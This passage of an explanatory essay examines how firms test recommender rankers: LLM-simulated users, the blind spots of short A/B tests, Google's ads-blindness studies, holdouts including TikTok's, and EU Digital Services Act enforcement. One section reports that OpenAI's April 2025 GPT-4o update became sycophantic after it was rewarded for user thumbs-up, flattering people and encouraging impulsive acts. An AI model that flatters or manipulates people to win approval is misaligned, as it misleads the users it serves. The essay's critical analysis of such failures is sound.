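Language models can simulate users who read the posts, as Larooij and Törnberg's did. Such users are useful for testing a ranker only if they react as people would. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommenders that act as agents, says that simulated users should match both the distribution of real users' behaviour and how that behaviour responds to changes. The second standard is harder to meet. A simulated population might click on political posts as often as real people do today, but react differently when a new ranker doubles the number of those posts.

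*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), which compared simulated and real users in conversations with a practical goal, reported that such direct comparisons were scarce. *Thought-Augmented Planning for LLM-Powered Interactive Recommender Agent* (2025) used simulated users to evaluate a recommender but acknowledged that they still differ from real users.

*SR-Agent* (2026) cites an evaluation of how simulated users choose items, express preferences, ask for recommendations and give feedback, which found that they can deviate systematically from people. Unlike random noise, such errors do not average out over a large simulated population. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) identified one of them. Researchers often describe a simulated user as more or less active, intending to change only how long the user browses, but the description also changed what the user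 appeared to like, which distorted measures of satisfaction. A firm comparing two rankers on such users could mistake an error in the simulation for a difference in quality.

*Mirroring Users* (2025) found that language models matched people's preferences significantly better after training on feedback from real recommenders. But that feedback comes from people using old rankers, so the models may still fail to predict how people would react to a feed unlike any they have seen. Carroll and colleagues' forecasts have the same weakness.

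Slow changes in users' tastes are also hard to simulate. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) reports that many simulators still depend on scripted interactions or are only loosely matched to real behaviour, which limits how varied and coherent their users are over time. If a simulated user's tastes are inconsistent from one session to the next, the test can't show whether a ranker would gradually change a real person's tastes.

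For polarisation, a good check would be to repeat a finished field experiment with simulated users. In Piccardi's trial on X, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party about 2 points warmer after a week. Researchers could show simulated users the same feeds and see whether their ratings moved by a similar amount, then do the same with trials that found no effect. The training data of the language model simulating the users would have to end before the results came out, since otherwise the model might just reproduce them.

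## Trial releases and the effects they miss

Stored data and simulated users can't show how real people will react to a new ranker, so firms usually finish with an A/B test on a small share of users, lasting a few days or weeks. Software randomly assigns people to the old or new version, and both groups live through the same news and holidays, so any difference between them that is too large to be chance comes from the ranker. Facebook runs thousands of these tests every day, according to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*.

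An A/B test reliably shows whether a new version changes the chosen measure during the trial, while most people still have the old version. A harmful ranker can therefore pass if its harm doesn't affect that measure, appears after the trial, or arises only once most people have the new version.

### Why a harmful ranker can pass

Trial releases usually measure some form of engagement. Suppose a higher weight on replies moves posts sneering at the local council up the feed and raises replies by 2%. The test would count as a success even if readers had also come to despise the council's supporters, because nobody surveyed readers' attitudes.

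Most tests are also short. A few days is long enough to see whether people click more, but most people won't follow new accounts, tire of politics or change their view of a party in that time. Slow effects may also be hard to undo. Turning on X's ranker changed people's political views, and they didn't change back when it was turned off.

The comparison also assumes no interference between users, but people with the new ranker write replies that people with the old one read, and authors write for both groups at once.

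Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) described all three problems in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, drawing on their work on Google's search advertising. They noted that a measure of what "works well" is hard to find, that changes in behaviour take months, and that a trial that randomises only users can't capture the reactions of advertisers and publishers.

### How a small trial looks to an author

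Suppose a new ranker shows hostile posts 30% more to the users who have it. A columnist's hostile posts normally get 10,000 views. The firm tries the ranker on 1% of users, spread evenly over every author's audience, so 100 of those views come from people in the trial. Those 100 views become 130, which raises the columnist's total to 10,030.

rise in an author's reach = share of the audience in the trial × rise in exposure

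| Share of users with the new ranker | Views of a hostile post | Rise in reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0% |
| 1% | 10,030 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10,300 | 3% |
| 50% | 11,500 | 15% |
| 100% | 13,000 | 30% |

A post's reach varies from day to day by far more than 0.3%, so the columnist won't notice the trial and has no reason to write differently. At full release the reward is a 30% increase in reach, which a politician's media team would probably notice.

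If authors then wrote a fifth more hostile posts, readers' exposure to hostility would rise by about 56% (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56), rather than the 30% predicted from the trial. The trial would have measured the ranker's immediate effect correctly, but only for the mix of posts that authors were writing before the release.

A bigger trial doesn't solve this. With half of all users in the trial, the reward to authors is half as large as it would be at full release, so suppose they write 10% more hostile posts. Exposure to hostile posts then rises by 43% for people with the new ranker (1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43) and by 10% for everyone else. The first group still sees 30% more hostility than the second (1.43 ÷ 1.10 = 1.3), the same difference as in a smaller trial, even though hostility has now risen for both groups.

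### What Google learned about advertisements

Google's search advertising is a well-documented case of a slow effect that short tests missed. Showing more ads raises revenue immediately. But people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness, and this reduces revenue later.

Running an ordinary test for longer wasn't enough to measure the slow effect. The extra ads also had a large immediate effect on clicks, and its size varied with the seasons and with other updates to the system. Those variations could be bigger than the slow effect, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for them with a statistical model.

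They changed the experiment instead, showing both groups the same ads after several months. Any difference that remained had to come from what people had seen earlier. If the group that had seen extra ads now clicked on 1.8% of ads and the control group on 2.0%, the extra ads would have made people 10% less willing to click.

This design gives no result until the experiment ends, so the researchers also gave the new version to a second group for just one day at a time. Each day they drew this group anew from people who normally had the old version. The one-day group and the long-term group saw the same kind of ads that day, but only the long-term group had months of experience with the new version. Comparing the two let Google track people's learning as it happened.

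People's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along this curve:

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−rt))

The same learning rate, r, fitted ten different changes to the ads fairly well. If half of the final change appeared in the first 30 days, a one-week test would detect about 15% of the final change and a three-month test about 88%. Google's long-term studies typically lasted about three months. The *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* also cites industry experience that people take around three months to adjust to a changed platform.

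*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on drove the learning. Google changed its ad auction as a result and, over two years, halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. The paper reports that this was good for both users and the business, whereas short tests might have supported showing more ads.

A platform could use the same design to test a feed. It would give two groups different rankers for three months, then give both groups the same ranker for a week and check whether one group replied more angrily or sought out more extreme accounts. However, Google had a strong commercial reason to look for ads blindness and already logged the clicks it needed. A platform has less reason to look for contempt between political parties, which its logs don't record. The design also can't show how authors would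 respond, because it still randomises individual users.

### Trials that could find more

To learn how authors respond to a new ranker, a firm can give it to everyone in some communities and to nobody in others. If 80% of a local newspaper's readers live in a town with the new ranker, the paper's hostile posts gain 24% more reach, which its editors might notice. A national politician with 2% of their audience in that town gains only 0.6% more reach on such posts. Trials in towns can therefore show how local authors adapt, but testing the effect on national politics would require randomising whole countries.

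The main cost is statistical. People in the same town resemble one another and read the same local news, so each extra person adds less information than in an ordinary trial:

effective sample = number of people ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of people per town, and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between towns. With 100 towns of 10,000 users each and a ρ of 0.01, a million people provide about as much information as 9,900 people assigned individually. Such a trial would usually miss an effect as small as the one in the Ranking Challenge, although the effect might be larger once authors and neighbours had also adapted.

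The problem is worse with countries, because there are few of them and one election or scandal can obscure the ranker's effect. A firm that intends to release a ranker everywhere could still randomise the order in which countries get it and survey people in all of them. Facebook could have learnt more from its 2018 change this way, though the launch would have been slower.

A long-term holdout is a group that keeps an old version for months or years after everyone else has moved on. Collis explains that Facebook keeps one that receives none of its experimental changes, which lets the company measure their combined effect. If 50 updates each increased exposure to hostile posts by 0.5%, no single test would cause much concern, but together the updates would increase it by 28%. People in the holdout still read posts by authors who have adapted to the new ranker, so this method also misses part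 of the effect.

Holdouts can also leave people without protection. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that in 2021 TikTok began withholding a new safety feature from 10% of its American users, or about 15 million people. The feature was meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of the users without it was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. An internal review found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, 73% of them about sadness or personal struggles, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026).

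New York's attorney general has added the experiment to a lawsuit against TikTok. The company confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep the original version during its tests, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. We can't tell from a single death what the feature would have changed. But the test was reportedly meant to find out whether the feature reduced the time people spent on TikTok. If so, the company exposed the holdout group to a possible harm that the test was not designed to measure. A more defensible holdout would exclude children, measure the harm directly and end as soon as the feature's benefit was clear.

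A firm can also randomise authors. It could apply the new ranking rule to the posts of 1% of authors, for all of their readers, and see whether those authors began to write differently. Each would get the full 30% reward for hostility. Most readers would see few of these posts, so the firm would need a separate trial to measure the effect on readers, and would then have to combine the results. The firm would still miss the effect of authors copying whatever works for their rivals. Authors in the trial would also gain some of their reach at the expense of authors outside it, so the trial would exaggerate the reward available to everyone at full release.

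Outcome surveys are cheaper. The Ranking Challenge inserted a survey question into participants' feeds every week, and a platform could do the same. A firm would need about 21,500 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.027 standard deviations, the effect found in that trial. If only 2% of people answered, it would have to survey about 1.1 million people in each group, which is feasible for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Dropout and non-response could bias the results, as they can in field experiments.

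The firm should decide in advance which survey results would stop the launch, since a survey is of little use if a bad result is ignored. It might, for instance, halt if ratings of the other party fell by more than one point out of 100. Such a rule will sometimes stop a harmless ranker, and repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, so a firm that checked every week would need a stricter threshold at each check than if it checked only once. The firm would also have to say who can override the rule, since the temptation to do so is greatest when engagement is up.

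### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no such rule when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. ChatGPT is a chatbot, not a recommender, but OpenAI also trained the model partly on users' reactions and used an A/B test to help decide whether to release the update.

The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

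Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' response.

The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. It started restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

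OpenAI counted thumbs-up ratings in the A/B test as well as in training, which was part of the problem. If people reward flattery, a model that has learnt to flatter them will do well in both. A larger trial with the same measure would only have made the company more confident. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

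Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises a New York Times report that the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. According to that report, the version had won its A/B tests because people came back more often. Whether the testers noticed the problem without naming it, or named it and managers overruled them, good test results outweighed their judgement.

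OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. These commitments address the failure directly, but OpenAI didn't say how serious a concern would have to be to stop a launch.

The company discovered its mistake within three days, partly because sycophancy is visible in a single answer. A feed's effects on political hostility are spread over thousands of posts and many people, so no single post would reveal them. A platform that relied on complaints after launch would probably wait much longer for a warning.

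### What European law requires before a launch

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires large platforms to look for some of these effects. Under Article 34, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, children and mental health. They must also do so before launching any functionality "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The assessment must consider how the design of their recommenders affects the risks, and Article 35 requires platforms to take effective measures to reduce them.

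The Act leaves a lot to the firm because it doesn't define a critical impact, require a trial or make the firm wait for approval. A firm could decide that changing a few ranking weights isn't a new functionality, even though Facebook's 2018 ranking change affected what political parties published.

The duty has had some effect. In April 2024 the European Commission, which enforces the Act on the largest platforms, opened proceedings against TikTok for launching a rewards programme in France and Spain without first assessing its risks. The programme gave people points for watching and liking videos. TikTok suspended it within days and later made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. Outsiders could see this programme, but they may never learn that a firm has changed a weight in its recommender.

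TikTok's 2025 risk assessment treated its recommender loosely. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the company acknowledged that repeated videos on one theme can harm people even if each video follows TikTok's rules. But it rated this risk only as part of a broad category that also included risks such as spending too long on the app. TikTok rated the whole category "medium-high" before its safeguards and "medium" after them.

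TikTok's main safeguard is software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but the assessment doesn't specify how many similar videos are too many. To support the lower rating, TikTok pointed to the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola observes that this number isn't evidence about the safeguard, which deals with videos that don't break the rules. A useful figure would be how often people still got five or ten similar videos in a row, compared with a group without the safeguard.

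Other platforms' reports have similar gaps. The first round mostly neglected the role of platform design and gave few details of data or methods, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive improvement on elections and public debate in the reports published in November 2025. Platforms also have up to three months after receiving their audits to publish these reports, as the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* explains, so the public may read about a risk long after the launch.

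### Enforcement and access to data

The Commission has become much more active on recommenders in 2026. In February it preliminarily found TikTok in breach over addictive features, including its personalised recommender, and in July it reached a similar view of Facebook and Instagram (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026).

On 6 November the European Commission went further and challenged how TikTok's For You feed works. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which people who interact with videos about sadness or body image get more of them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

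Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that TikTok's software for varying the feed was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what people say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. Because the Commission has kept its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, outsiders can't yet check how strong the evidence is.

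TikTok can still contest the findings, which it has called "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue. The case concerns mental health, not polarisation, and it came years after people began using the feed. It still shows that regulators can test a recommender's effect on exposure without access to its code. A case about polarisation would be harder to prove, because investigators would also have to show that the exposure changed how people feel about one another.

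The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

Independent researchers could do some of this work if they had the data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and the detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Those rules list the results of A/B tests run before a feature's launch as an example of data they can request. These results could reveal effects that a firm measured but didn't publish, though not effects it never measured, and access to them doesn't let researchers run their own trials.

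Researchers have also had difficulty getting access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to such data.

### The "Better Feeds" proposals

In March 2025, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, published *Better Feeds*, a guide proposing rules that would make firms measure more. Its central idea is that recommenders should serve "long-term user value", meaning what people want for themselves on reflection, not just what they click on.

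The guide recommends that platforms disclose the data and weights their recommenders use and how they measure long-term value. It also recommends that people have simple controls over their feeds and that children's feeds serve long-term value by default. Platforms would run holdout experiments for at least a year and publish the overall results, which independent auditors would check. Firms would therefore have to keep measuring a ranker's effects even if engagement rose in a week-long trial.

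Platforms and their trade groups have made several objections to rules of this kind, including a constitutional one. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block a 2024 California law that restricts personalised feeds for children, arguing that selecting and ordering posts is protected speech. In another NetChoice case that year, the US Supreme Court treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards in a feed as expression. The Court left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, which is close to how a pure engagement ranker works.

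Platforms also argue that publishing weights would help spammers and competitors. But creators adapt to secret rules too, as YouTube's reply girls did, and X has continued to publish much of its code.

Long-term value is also hard to define. A firm could choose a survey question that makes its feed look good, and a person may sincerely value a feed that makes them more hostile to their opponents. A rule based only on what users want for themselves would therefore miss some harm to other people, unless the holdout experiments also measured hostility. Publishing those results would help spammers less than publishing the ranker's weights, because knowing how a year with a ranker affected people's feelings about the other party doesn't tell anyone how to write a post that it will promote.
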